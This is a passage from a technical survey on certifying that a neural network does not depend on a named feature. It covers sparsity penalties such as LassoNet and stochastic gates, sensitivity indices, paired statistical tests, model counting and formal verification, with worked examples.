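With M = 10 and θj = 0.02, for instance, no first-layer weight on feature j can exceed 0.2 in magnitude. If θj = 0, the feature's first-layer weights and skip weight are all zero, so the network ignores the feature exactly. Zero first-layer weights alone don't guarantee this, because the skip weight can still be non-zero. An auditor of a LassoNet model should therefore check θj. Setting M = 0 gives the ordinary lasso, while a very large M removes the constraint.

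Training starts with all the features and raises λ in small steps until none are left, which produces a series of networks with fewer and fewer inputs. In one test, Lemhadri and colleagues added 13 columns of random noise to the 13 real features in a dataset of Boston house prices. The network with the lowest test error kept 12 real features and one noise column. In another demonstration, a network distinguished handwritten fives from sixes using 220 pixels of each image and exactly ignored the other 564.

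*Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* puts a random multiplier in front of each input instead. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) defines the gate on feature d as

zd = max(0, min(1, μd + εd)),

where training adjusts μd and εd is fresh normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The penalty is λ times the expected number of open gates, which is a smooth function of the μd, so ordinary gradient descent can minimize it. After training, the developer removes the noise and fixes each gate at max(0, min(1, μd)). Any gate with μd ≤ 0 is then exactly closed.

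A stochastic gate can be zero after training even if the column of first-layer weights behind it is not, because the gate can open during training. If μd = −0.2 and σ = 0.5, it opens about a third of the time. The auditor should therefore multiply each column by its gate before checking it. When the signal in the data is weak, *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* recommends stopping early and selecting only features whose gates exceed a cutoff such as 0.5. A gate at 0.3 then counts as unselected, but it still passes on 30% of the input unless the developer sets it to zero.

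A gate has to come before every route through the network. *GRAFT* (Ashhad, Hoehndorf and Henao, 2026) puts one set of gates ahead of both the linear and nonlinear parts of a model that predicts how long patients survive. They tested it on breast cancer data by adding ten noise features for every real one. The share of patient pairs that the model ranked in the right order fell only from 67.3% to 66.9%, compared with a fall from 67.6% to 61.8% without gates. This is good evidence that the gates suppress noise, but nearly closed gates could produce the same result, so the test does not replace checking that the noise features' gates are exactly zero.

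D-Gating writes each column as a product of D factors, namely a vector ω of the same length as the column and D − 1 single numbers. Training then applies the ordinary penalty on squared weights to all the factors. To see why this empties columns, take D = 2, so that w = γω. The penalty is

(λ/2)(‖ω‖² + γ²) ≥ λ·‖ω‖·|γ| = λ‖w‖,

with equality when ‖ω‖ = |γ|. Training can always lower the penalty by balancing the two factors without changing w, so at any minimum the penalty equals that of the group lasso. Kolb and colleagues prove that the two objectives have the same local minima. With more factors, the penalty becomes λ‖w‖^(2/D), which rises more steeply near zero and more slowly for long columns.

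The objective is smooth, so ordinary gradient descent no longer jumps back and forth across zero. But it generally approaches zero without reaching it in a finite number of steps, so an auditor should still check the final weights for exact zeros.

Kolb and colleagues compared D-Gating with LassoNet and an older kernel-based method on six datasets, using the same network and five random starting points. With two factors, D-Gating was often less accurate than either competitor. With three or four, it was more accurate than both at almost every number of selected features. These results can help a developer choose a method, but they don't affect the certificate, since a zero column is equally conclusive whichever method produced it.

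### Which features a penalty removes

Dinh and Ho's first paper answers the statistical question of whether such a procedure finds the right features for networks with one hidden layer, and *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (Dinh and Ho, 2020) extends the result to deep networks. Their procedure trains the network twice, first with the group lasso and then with the adaptive group lasso, which divides the penalty on each column by a power of that column's length after the first round. If the power is 2 and two columns had lengths of 2 and 0.01, the second round penalizes the shorter one 40,000 times as strongly.

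The theorem says that, as the number of training examples grows, the probability approaches 1 that the final network has a zero column for every feature the true function ignores and a non-zero column for every other feature. It relies on several assumptions:

- The outcome is a function that the chosen network can compute exactly, plus random noise, and the size of the network stays fixed as the data grow.
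- The inputs have a continuous, positive probability density over a bounded open region.
- The activation functions are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. This includes the smooth S-shaped function tanh but excludes ReLU.
- Training finds the global minimum of the penalized objective in both rounds.
- The penalties shrink at suitable rates as the data grow. The rate for the second round depends on the shape of the loss around its minima, which a developer will rarely know.

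The theorem's density assumption rules out duplicated inputs and binary inputs such as sex coded as 0 or 1. Also, no practical training algorithm guarantees a global minimum for a deep network.

Dinh and Ho tested the two-round procedure on 100 simulated datasets of 5,000 examples, with 50 inputs of which 10 mattered. It found exactly the right set 63 times, while the group lasso alone never did. The group lasso almost always kept the relevant inputs but also kept some irrelevant ones. The two-round procedure dropped the irrelevant inputs but sometimes dropped relevant ones too. Dropping a relevant input reduces the network's accuracy but doesn't undermine certification, because a network with an empty column ignores that feature whether or not it was relevant.

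More importantly, the theorem guarantees that features that help to predict the outcome keep non-zero columns. If an applicant's age predicts default once the other inputs are known, the procedure will not remove age from a credit model. Sparsity penalties remove features that contribute too little to prediction, but an auditor usually names a feature for a different reason, such as a law against using it, and that feature may well be predictive.

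A developer who wants to remove a particular feature can put a much larger penalty on its column alone. Let g be the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the column when the column is zero. A small move away from zero reduces the loss by at most about ‖g‖ per unit of length and adds λ per unit to the penalty, so zero is a local minimum if λ is greater than ‖g‖. But if the penalty is strong enough to set the column to zero, the developer might as well delete the input and retrain. With either method, other inputs may still act as proxies for the removed feature.

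The selected features can also vary from one training run to the next. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial LassoNet*, measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two runs both select divided by the number that at least one of them selects. They used images of digits whose color was correlated with the label during training, and kept about 3% of the input features. LassoNet's index was 0.456, which means that two sets of equal size would share about 63% of their features. Including training inputs shifted slightly in the direction that most increases the loss raised the index to 0.519. On a dataset of protein levels in mice, the same change raised it from 0.66 to 0.71.

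So even the improved method often selects different features after a new random start. A certificate based on a zero column applies to only one set of weights, so the developer has to repeat the check after every retraining. The instability also weakens any argument that a feature is useless because one network dropped it.

### Small weights can have large effects

Penalties often leave a column that is very short but not zero. To find out how much it could matter, let L be a Lipschitz constant of the layers after the first sums. This means that if those sums change by a vector of length s, the score changes by at most L·s. When feature j changes by t, the sums change by the vector t·wj, so

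change in score ≤ ‖wj‖ × L × |t|.

If the column has a length of 0.001 and L is 2,000, the score can still change by 2 for each unit of the feature.

Such combinations are easy to produce, because ReLU(z/1000) = ReLU(z)/1000. We can divide all the first-layer weights and biases of the small network by 1,000 and multiply its output weights by 1,000 without changing any score. The length of x2's column falls from 1.73 to 0.00173, while L rises from 2 to 2,000. Moving x2 from 0 to −3 still lowers the score by 2, so an auditor who dismissed x2 because of its short column would be wrong. We can't infer a feature's effect from the length of its column unless we also know the scale of the later layers.

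The bound is a valid certificate for a tolerance δ if ‖wj‖ × L × r ≤ δ, where r is the range of the feature. To guarantee a tolerance of 0.01 with L = 2,000 and r = 1, the column must be no longer than 0.000005. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. When x2 ranges from −3 to 1, it allows the small network's score to change by 13.9, although the true maximum is 2. It ignores the cancellation between nodes, and deeper networks usually make matters worse because the simplest way to bound L is to multiply together a separate bound for each layer. (Gradient penalties, covered in the next section, act on the network's response to the feature instead of on its weights.)

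### Training from a fair start

In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) try to guarantee non-dependence without setting a column of weights to zero. They aim for individual fairness, also called dependency fairness, which means that a sensitive attribute never changes the decision. They start with a network that already has this property and try to preserve it throughout training.

A network whose weights are all zero is fair but can hardly learn, so the starting networks have small random weights instead. Fairify, a program that tries to prove fairness over the whole input domain, proved all six of them fair, taking 2 to 38 minutes for each. It had not proved fairness over the whole domain for any of 25 trained networks from earlier research.

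Training then uses randomized response, a technique that survey researchers developed to protect people who answer sensitive questions. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. For each training record, it keeps the true value of the attribute with probability p = e^γ/(e^γ + m − 1), where m is the number of possible values and γ is a setting chosen in advance. Otherwise it substitutes one of the other values at random.
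2. It calculates the gradient of the loss from the altered records, and may repeat the random draws and average the results.
3. It updates the weights by ordinary gradient descent.

With two possible values, γ = 2 keeps the true value 88% of the time, and γ = 0 replaces it with either value with equal probability.

The theorem covers a single update of a network that is already fair. It requires a γ for which certain derivatives inside the network average to zero over the random values of the attribute, for every setting of the other inputs. For a weight that connects an attribute coded −1 or +1 to an active first-layer node, the derivative is the attribute's value. Its average is zero only if γ is 0, which means the network has to train on random attribute values that are equally likely to be −1 or +1.

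Under this condition, the theorem's conclusion is that the updated network "is expected to be individually fair". The proof uses a linear approximation for the effect of a small update and assumes that the variance of the random draws goes to zero. Zhang and Sun also bound the probability that an update exceeds a given size, and this bound shrinks as the number of draws increases. Their further claim that training a fair network is guaranteed to produce another fair network does not follow, because an update can be zero on average without being zero in any particular run.

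A model with one weight can show this. Its score is w·s, where s is −1 or +1, and it approves anyone whose score is above 0. At w = 0 everyone gets the same decision. Suppose we train it on one record with a target score of 1, using squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, and choose s by a coin toss. The update moves w to 0.2 if the toss gives +1 and to −0.2 if it gives −1. The average update is zero, as the theorem implies, but in both cases the model approves one group and refuses the other. Averaging the update over 100 coin tosses usually makes w smaller, but w is exactly zero only about 8% of the time, and any other value still separates the groups.

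The guarantee is therefore not deterministic and does not cover every input of the trained network. The experiments don't fill this gap, because Zhang and Sun used Fairify only on the starting networks. They tested the trained networks by changing the attribute for each person in the test data and checking whether the decision changed. No decision changed on any of the six datasets. The table gives their results for one attribute per dataset.

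| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy of the fair starting network | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after Zhang and Sun's training | Test decisions unaffected by the attribute after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, gender | 75.4% | 83.3% | 83.2% | 96.4% |
| Bank marketing, age | 71.0% | 89.0% | 88.5% | 84.2% |
| German credit, gender | 75.6% | 75.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |
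| Compas reoffending, race | 55.6% | 72.5% | 67.8% | 90.1% |
| Patient mortality, gender | 68.0% | 80.7% | 80.7% | 64.1% |
| Bar exam, gender | 73.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 25.6% |

Across the nine combinations of dataset and attribute tested, the method's accuracy averaged 80.2%, compared with 80.8% for ordinary training. The largest drop in accuracy was almost 5 percentage points, on the Compas data. On the census data, the method took about 2% longer than ordinary training.

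These results are good, but they come from testing. The German credit data include 1,000 people, 200 of them in the test set. If none of 200 randomly chosen people is affected, we can be 95% confident only that the attribute affects fewer than about 1.5% of similar people. The claim about the whole domain also covers unusual combinations of inputs, for which the test provides no such limit.

Zhang and Sun compared their method with ordinary training and three other fairness methods, but not with a network trained without the attribute. Such a network would satisfy their definition exactly for every input, because it has no column of weights for the attribute. If their training makes the attribute almost irrelevant, a developer could also set the attribute's column of weights to zero afterwards and get the same guarantee, probably with little loss of accuracy.

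## Measured sensitivity: derivatives, variance shares and paired tests

If a feature's first-layer column is not zero, an auditor can still measure how much the output changes when the feature changes. The measurement may be a slope, a share of the output's variance, or a count of changed outputs among pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature. Each can support a numerical claim about how little the feature matters, but a claim based on samples may not hold for inputs that weren't sampled.

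### When a zero derivative is a proof

The partial derivative ∂f/∂xj is the rate at which the score changes when feature j moves slightly and every other input stays fixed. The change in the score between two values of the feature is the integral of this derivative over the values in between, so a derivative that is zero throughout a box proves exact non-dependence there. In the small network from the first section, the derivative for x2 is 0 above −1 and 1 below −1, which agrees with the algebra.

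The derivative test requires the feature's range to have no gaps. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, give the example of a variable that lies either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. A smooth function can equal 0 on the lower interval and 1 on the upper one, with zero slope at every value the variable can take. Binary features are the extreme case. Suppose a form codes sex as s = 0 or 1, and the score contains the terms ReLU(s − 0.25) − ReLU(s − 0.75). The slope is zero at both codes, but changing s from 0 to 1 raises the score by 0.5. For a binary feature, the auditor should run the network at both values instead of using the derivative.

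Software can also report a wrong slope at the corner of a ReLU, because it usually sets the slope of ReLU(z) at z = 0 to zero. In the small network, this convention gives a slope of −1 at x2 = 0, where the true slope is 0. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its true slope is 1 everywhere, but the convention gives 0 at x = 0.

These derivatives measure changes in the network's score. A yes-or-no decision based on that score changes only where the score crosses the threshold, so the decision's derivative is zero at almost every input, whether or not the feature matters.

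Zero slopes at sampled points also don't prove anything about the points in between. An auditor who checked five random inputs from the wide domain, with x2 between −3 and 1, would have a 3% chance of finding a zero slope at all five.

### Gradient penalties

Developers can push derivatives towards zero during training. *The Neural LASSO* (Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2017) penalised the sum of the absolute derivatives of a network's output with respect to its inputs. On census data with 89 inputs, this reduced the average number of "effective" features per person from 35 to 9 and slightly improved the network's predictions of income. An L1 penalty on the weights reduced the number to 15. When the task was to tell two newsgroups apart, with 5,000 words as inputs, the derivative penalty reduced the number from 4,167 to 35 but made the network clearly worse at the task.

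Ross and colleagues counted a feature as effective if its derivative was at least a tenth of the largest derivative for that example, so an uncounted feature can still affect the output. The penalty applies only at the training points, so the network's derivatives can be large elsewhere.

This penalty can also miss a network's reliance on a feature, so a network trained with it needs the same audit as any other. The penalty acts on the derivative of the sum of the log probabilities of the classes. With two classes and a predicted probability p, that derivative is (1 − 2p) times the slope of the log-odds, which is zero at p = 0.5 however strongly the network responds to the feature. If the decision threshold is 50%, the penalty therefore has little or no effect on people near the threshold, whose decisions a small change could reverse. It also favors predictions near 50%, and Ross and colleagues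 noticed that their penalized networks were less certain.

### Significance tests

Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, turned the derivative into a statistical test. Their statistic is the mean squared derivative over the data,

ν = average of (∂f/∂xj)²,

where squaring stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling. The test asks whether this number is larger than chance would produce.

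The null hypothesis, however, is that the true regression function, meaning the average outcome for given inputs, has zero slope in feature j. The trained network is only an estimate of that function. A feature with an insignificant test result may therefore be useless for prediction, but the network can still respond to it.

The paper's own simulation used 100,000 examples with eight features, the last of which, X8, had no influence on the outcome. The trained network's mean squared derivative for X8 was 0.0000042, against 0.01 for the weakest relevant feature. The X8 value corresponds to a typical slope of about 0.002, so the network responded very slightly to X8 and failed exact non-dependence, even though the null hypothesis was true.

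The test also relies on strong assumptions. The network must have a single hidden layer of S-shaped units whose number grows with the data at a limited rate. The inputs need a positive density over a whole box, which excludes binary features. The significance cutoff is correct only in the limit of large samples. Horel and Giesecke repeated the simulation on 250 datasets with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The test wrongly flagged X8 in 35% of the datasets with one way of computing the cutoff, and in none with another.

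Even a perfect significance test is poorly suited to certification, because it is designed to detect an effect and certification requires evidence that there is none. Failing to find a significant effect is weak evidence of no effect, particularly in a small dataset. In a large dataset, almost every feature is significant. In a model of 76,247 house sales in California, all but four of the 68 features were.

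Later versions relax some of the requirements. *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (2023) estimates the cutoff by resampling instead of using a large-sample formula. *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks* (2024) can test a single input or a region, which helps with features that matter only above some value. Both still use the network to learn about the data. An auditor of a finished network doesn't need to infer the true regression function and can compute the network's own slopes.

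### The total sensitivity index

Suppose we draw all the inputs at random, independently of each other, and the resulting scores have variance V. If we then fix every input except the named one, some variance may remain. The total sensitivity index S, also called the total Sobol index, is this remaining variance averaged over the values of the fixed inputs and divided by V.

Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, give a formula that makes S easy to estimate:

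V·S = ½ × average of (f(x) − f(x′))²,

where x′ is a copy of x in which only the named feature has a new random value. The factor of ½ is there because two independent draws from the same distribution differ, in mean square, by twice its variance. For a category spread over several inputs, the auditor redraws the whole group.

A square is never negative, so S can be zero only if f(x) = f(x′) with probability 1. In general, the two scores could still differ on a set of pairs with probability zero. This can't happen with a ReLU network if the random inputs can fall anywhere in the box. The network's score is continuous, so if one pair of inputs received different scores, all sufficiently similar pairs would too. Together, those pairs have a positive probability, so S would be positive.

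This argument depends on drawing the inputs independently. If x1 and x2 were always equal, fixing x1 would also fix x2, and the index of x2 would be zero even for a network that returns x2.

On the wide domain, the small network's inputs are uniform, with x1 from 0 to 10 and x2 from −3 to 1. The x1 term has a variance of 8.33 and the x2 terms have a variance of 0.42, so V = 8.75 and S = 4.8%. Roustant and colleagues mention 5% as a possible cutoff below which an input counts as not influential. By that rule x2 would count as not influential, yet it can change the score by 2, and redrawing it reverses one decision in 15. S is low only because x1 varies so much, so an auditor should ask for V·S as well as S.

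A related quantity, the first-order index, measures how much of the variance a feature explains on its own. It can be zero even when the feature matters a lot. If the score is x1·x2 and both inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, knowing x2 alone does not change the expected score, so its first-order index is 0, while its total index is 1. The first-order index is often easier to obtain. *A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) analyzes an estimator that needs only a list of past inputs and outputs. An auditor who has a vendor's logs but cannot run the model could use it, but a first-order index of zero would not show that the model ignores the feature.

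Estimating the indices takes many runs of the network. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) computed them for a tiny network whose inputs included glucose, body mass index and age, with sample sizes from 128 to 65,536. Even for a network this small, separating the confidence intervals of the different inputs took a large sample. When each run takes a lot of computation, the auditor can fit a substitute that takes less and compute its indices instead. *Sensitivity-Aware Surrogate Modeling with Random Feature Expansions* (2026) bounds the error this introduces.

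### Bounding the index with derivatives

A function whose slopes are small cannot stray far from its average. Sobol and Kucherenko used this to connect the two measurements. For a feature that is uniform between 0 and 1, they proved that

S ≤ ν/(π²V),

where ν is again the mean squared derivative. If the feature is uniform between a and b, the right-hand side is multiplied by (b − a)², as *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014) notes.

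In the small network, the slope for x2 is 1 on half of its range and 0 on the other half, so ν = 0.5. The range has length 4, so the bound is 16 × 0.5/(π² × 8.75), or 9.3%, compared with a true index of 4.8%. A variant described by Kucherenko and Iooss lowers the bound to 7.6% by giving less weight to slopes near the ends of the range, because a slope there separates only a few values from the rest. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) extends such weighting to features that are not uniformly distributed.

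Paired runs measure one feature at a time, but a single backward pass through the network yields the derivatives for all of them. According to Kucherenko and Iooss, this takes four to six times as much computation as one ordinary run. For a network with thousands of inputs, derivatives are therefore a quick way to find the few that deserve closer attention.

The bound is less useful as a certificate. It does not apply to binary features or to ranges with gaps, and the auditor normally estimates ν from a sample, so the result is only as reliable as the sample. Kucherenko and Iooss give a version that needs no sampling. If the absolute slope never exceeds C, then S ≤ C²/(12V) for a feature between 0 and 1. But an auditor who can prove that limit on the slope does not need the index, because the same limit proves that the feature never changes the score by more than C.

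### From an index to a probability

By the formula above, the mean squared change in the score when we redraw the feature is 2VS. If more than a certain share of pairs changed by over t, those pairs alone would push the mean above that value. Therefore

chance of a change above t ≤ 2VS/t².

With V = 1, S = 0.001 and t = 0.5, the chance is at most 0.8%. The same V and S also allow a change of 10 in one pair out of 50,000.

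This bound is often loose. In the small network, it allows a change of more than 1 in up to 83% of pairs, but only 31% change that much. An auditor who is already running pairs can get a tighter result by counting how many do.

### Paired tests

In a paired test, the auditor draws an input at random, makes a copy in which only the named feature has a new value, runs the network on both and compares the outputs. The comparison can be of scores, of scores to within a tolerance, or of decisions. It needs no access to the weights and no assumption about the network's structure. (The same idea works for a language model if the auditor changes one detail of a prompt.)

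Any pair whose outputs differ by more than the tolerance is a counterexample. If the test finds none, the auditor can still bound how common they are. If a share p of all pairs are counterexamples, the chance of finding none in n independent pairs is (1 − p)^n. For n = 3,000, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 0.1%. In general, the 95% limit when no counterexamples are found is roughly 3/n. If the claim allows some exceptions, one counterexample among the 3,000 pairs raises the limit to 0.16%, and five raise it to 0.35%.

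The calculation is simple, but it's easy to misapply:

- The auditor has to choose the number of pairs in advance. A vendor who runs many tests and submits the best one can obtain a clean result for a network that fails regularly.
- Redrawing a binary feature returns the old value about half the time, and those pairs can't reveal anything. Switching the value in every pair makes the same number of runs twice as informative.
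- Testing 20 features at once gives 20 chances of a false assurance. To be 95% confident about all of them, the auditor needs 99.75% confidence in each, which takes about 6,000 pairs per feature for the same limit of 0.1%.

Paired tests also put an upper limit on the sensitivity index, at least when the score has a known range. If the score always lies between 0 and 1, no squared change exceeds 1. If the score doesn't change in any of 3,000 pairs, then with 95% confidence the mean squared change is at most 0.001 and V·S is at most 0.0005. These limits hold for any network and any distribution of inputs, and can be recalculated for any sample size. The theory of the rank estimators mentioned earlier describes their error only as the sample size approaches infinity.

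### What sampling cannot exclude

A limit of 0.1% does not rule out rare dependence on a feature. Consider a network that uses an applicant's sex only when 20 other yes-or-no answers take one particular combination of values. Random answers match that combination about once in a million draws, so a test of 3,000 pairs would miss the dependence 99.7% of the time. Finding it with 95% probability would take about three million pairs. The sensitivity index would be tiny, and the sampled derivatives would all be zero. An ordinary network is unlikely to learn such a rule by accident, but a dishonest developer could build one in.

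The confidence limit also applies only to the distribution the auditor drew the inputs from. If we sample x2 only between −1 and 1, the small network passes every test in this section, although it responds to x2 when x2 is below −1.

Instead of sampling at random, the auditor can search for counterexamples, for example by following the gradient towards inputs where the feature has a larger effect. A search is more likely to find a rare failure. But if it finds none, the auditor can't report a confidence limit, because the inputs were not a random sample.

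### Counting with guarantees

Logical methods can count the inputs on which a feature matters without sampling them. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) presents NPAQ, a tool that does this for binarized networks, in which every weight is −1 or 1 and every node outputs a single bit. NPAQ translates a twin network, the pair of copies from the hardness proof, into a logical formula whose solutions are the inputs on which the two copies disagree.

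There are usually too many solutions to list, so the counter adds random conditions, each satisfied by about half of the remaining solutions, until only a few are left. If 10 solutions remain after 40 conditions, the estimate is 10 × 2^40. At NPAQ's standard settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with a probability of at least 80%. This guarantee holds even when solutions are so rare that testing random pairs would probably miss them. If there are no solutions, the solver proves that the decision does not depend on the feature.

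Baluta and colleagues trained four networks on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then changed sex, race or marital status while holding the other features fixed. Depending on the network and the feature, the prediction stayed the same for between 72.5% and 89.2% of all possible inputs, so none of the networks came close to ignoring any of the three features. Their tool, NPAQ, solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within a day each, for networks with up to 51,410 parameters.

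For shares this large, sampling would have been the better method. If the prediction changes for 19% of inputs, 3,000 random pairs will usually give an estimate within about 1.4 percentage points, whereas a factor of 1.8 allows an estimate anywhere from 11% to 34%. In practice the counts were more accurate than that. Tightening the factor to 1.1 changed three of them by about 10% at most, but took 11 to 26 times as long. NPAQ also gives every combination of inputs the same weight, including those that match no real person.

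A count is only a certificate if someone else can check it. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) present a counter that produces a proof with each answer, and a separate, formally verified program that checks the proof. Together they handled 86% of 960 counting problems, compared with 4% for the best earlier method with checkable proofs. During development, the checking exposed a bug in the solver that ordinary testing would have had trouble finding. The problems involved small changes to images, not named features, and the method still covers only binarized networks.

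For ordinary networks, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the probability that the output meets a condition. The algorithm splits the domain into boxes and calculates a range for the output on each one. If the range shows that the condition holds or fails throughout a box, that box's probability counts towards one of the limits. The algorithm splits the remaining boxes again.

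The small network shows how this would work for non-dependence. x2 cannot affect the decision in the boxes with x1 below 1 or above 3, which contain 80% of applicants, so redrawing x2 changes the decision in at most 20% of cases. Splitting the remaining region brings the limits closer to the true value of 6.7%.

Boetius and colleagues also tested the algorithm on whether approval rates are similar across groups, which is a different fairness question, and on aircraft collision avoidance. On the collision avoidance task, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) also compute a guaranteed range, but they decide where to split using samples near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outputs. Exact counting is #P-complete,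 so neither approach can be fast on every network, but both can give a useful partial answer when time runs out.

### Why attribution scores are weaker evidence

To support a claim that a network ignores a feature, vendors often cite scores from explanation software. The most common are permutation importance, which is the rise in prediction error after shuffling one feature's values among the test records; saliency maps, which show the derivatives at a single input; and Shapley values for single predictions.

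All of them can be zero for a feature that the model uses. Take the model

f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2³,

where x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the outcome to predict is simply x1. Moving x2 from 0 to 1 raises the score by 1. But x2 is unrelated to both x1 and the outcome, so shuffling it produces data with the same distribution as before. The expected error does not rise, and the permutation importance of x2 is zero. It would still be zero if the model used 100·x2³, because the error would be equally enormous before and after the shuffle.

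For someone with x2 = 0, the other two scores are also zero. The slope is 3x2², which is zero at x2 = 0. The Shapley value of x2 in this model is x2³ minus its average, and both terms are zero.

Computing the slopes or Shapley values for many people would reveal the dependence on x2, but using more permutations would not. If the inputs are independent and a feature's exact Shapley value is zero at every input, the model ignores that feature. A similar result holds for variances. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) restates a theorem by Owen that links Sobol indices to Shapley values based on variance. These values divide the variance of each interaction equally among the features involved, so a feature's value is zero only if its total sensitivity index is zero.

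However, software usually estimates Shapley values from a limited number of records. Like a paired test, it can miss a rare region, but it usually doesn't report a confidence limit. The paired test is also easier to interpret because it measures how often the output changes. A developer can also train a model so that a feature it uses receives little attribution.

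## Formal proof: how a verifier shows non-dependence

A paired test can miss a rare region of inputs where the feature matters. A verifier avoids this by checking whole sets of inputs at once. It is a program that takes the network's weights and a precise claim, and returns a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

### The twin network and the query

To certify that the small network ignores x2 to within δ, we give the verifier the twin network from the theory section, in which the copies share x1 but have separate values, x2 and x2′, of the named feature. The verifier then looks for a failure:

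Is there a point (x1, x2, x2′) in the domain with |f(x1, x2) − f(x1, x2′)| > δ?

If there is no such point, the claim is true. For a decision with an approval threshold of 1, the condition becomes f(x1, x2) ≥ 1 and f(x1, x2′) < 1. (One order is enough, because x2 and x2′ can trade places.)

*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) builds the twin as an ordinary network. Each of its weight matrices contains the original matrix twice along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so nothing passes from one copy to the other. An extra layer compares the two results, using |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). Boetius and Leue also put a small hand-built network in front of the copies. For non-dependence, this network would take the shared inputs once and the named feature twice, and assemble two full records. Another small network at the end would compute δ − |y − y′| from the two scores, so the claim to prove is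 that the final output is never negative. Many existing verifiers can handle a claim of that form.

Categorical features need more care because most combinations of the zeros and ones that encode them are invalid. Khedr and Shoukry divide the domain into parts with fixed categorical values and check each part separately. Ten yes-or-no features alone give 1,024 parts.

Many classifiers end with a sigmoid, a smooth function that turns the score into a probability. Linear methods cannot represent it exactly, so *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) removes it from the query. Two people receive different decisions only if their scores before the sigmoid lie on different sides of 0, so the query requires one positive and one negative score. As printed, this condition misses pairs in which one score is exactly 0.

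### Exact solvers

A ReLU node either passes on its input unchanged or outputs zero, and an exact solver treats these as separate cases. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") assumes one case for a node, works out the consequences and backtracks if they contradict each other. Mixed-integer programming instead gives each node a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the node's input z can range from l to u, with l < 0 < u, its output y must satisfy

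y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

With a = 1, these conditions leave only y = z. With a = 0, they leave only y = 0.

On the wide domain, where x2 runs from −3 to 1, three nodes in each copy of the small network can switch between on and off. Apart from boundary cases, only nine of the 64 combinations of settings for these six nodes can occur, because x2 in each copy must lie below −1, between −1 and 0, or above 0. Linear programming finds the largest difference within each combination, and the largest overall is 2, as in the first section. The verifier therefore returns a counterexample such as (2, 0, −3) for δ = 1.9 and a proof for δ = 2.

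The number of cases can grow exponentially with network size (see the theory section). *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) nevertheless uses this approach for claims that compare two runs of a classifier. The method passes two copies of the network to Marabou, an existing verifier, and replaces softmax, the function that turns several scores into probabilities, with an approximation that Marabou can handle.

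Even an exact proof usually assumes arithmetic without rounding. Urban and colleagues point out that their theorem would need special floating-point methods to cover rounding. In the small network, x2 cancels in exact arithmetic when it is between −1 and 1, but a computer's rounding can leave a remainder of about 10^−16. A certificate for the running program should therefore allow a small positive δ.

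### Enclosing each node between lines

Bound propagation computes limits for each node's output, layer by layer, instead of listing cases. The simplest limits are plain numbers. If x1 is between 0 and 10 and x2 is between −1 and 1, the four hidden nodes of the small network have the ranges 0 to 10, 0 to 1, 0 to 1 and 0 to 2, which puts the score between −2 and 12. Two scores in that range could differ by 14, although the true difference between the copies is 0. The ranges don't record that both copies receive the same x1, or that three of the nodes depend on the same x2.

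Limits that are linear functions of the inputs keep this information. On [−1, 1], the node ReLU(x2 + 1) is always on and equals x2 + 1. The other two nodes that receive x2 can switch, so we enclose each between parallel lines:

x2/2 ≤ ReLU(x2) ≤ x2/2 + 1/2

−x2/2 ≤ ReLU(−x2) ≤ −x2/2 + 1/2

The x2 part of the score is ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) − x2. Its upper limit is (x2/2 + 1/2) + x2/2 − x2 = 1/2, and by the same calculation its lower limit is −1/2. In the twin, x1 cancels and each copy's x2 part lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so the scores differ by at most 1. This proves non-dependence for δ = 1 but not for any smaller δ.

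The bound is too loose because the lines allow combinations that the network can't produce. At x2 = 0, for instance, they allow ReLU(x2) to be 1/2 while ReLU(−x2) is 0. Khedr and Shoukry's verifier uses a tighter enclosure, a triangle with the ReLU itself as its lower edges, but at x2 = 0 the triangle also allows ReLU(x2) to be 1/2, and the bound doesn't improve. A verifier that relies on such enclosures must run the real network on any counterexample it finds before reporting it.

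### Branch and bound

Branch and bound tightens loose bounds by dividing the problem. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The verifier computes bounds and stops if they prove the claim. Otherwise, it tests the suggested counterexample on the network. If the counterexample is false, the verifier splits the problem in two and repeats the procedure on each part.

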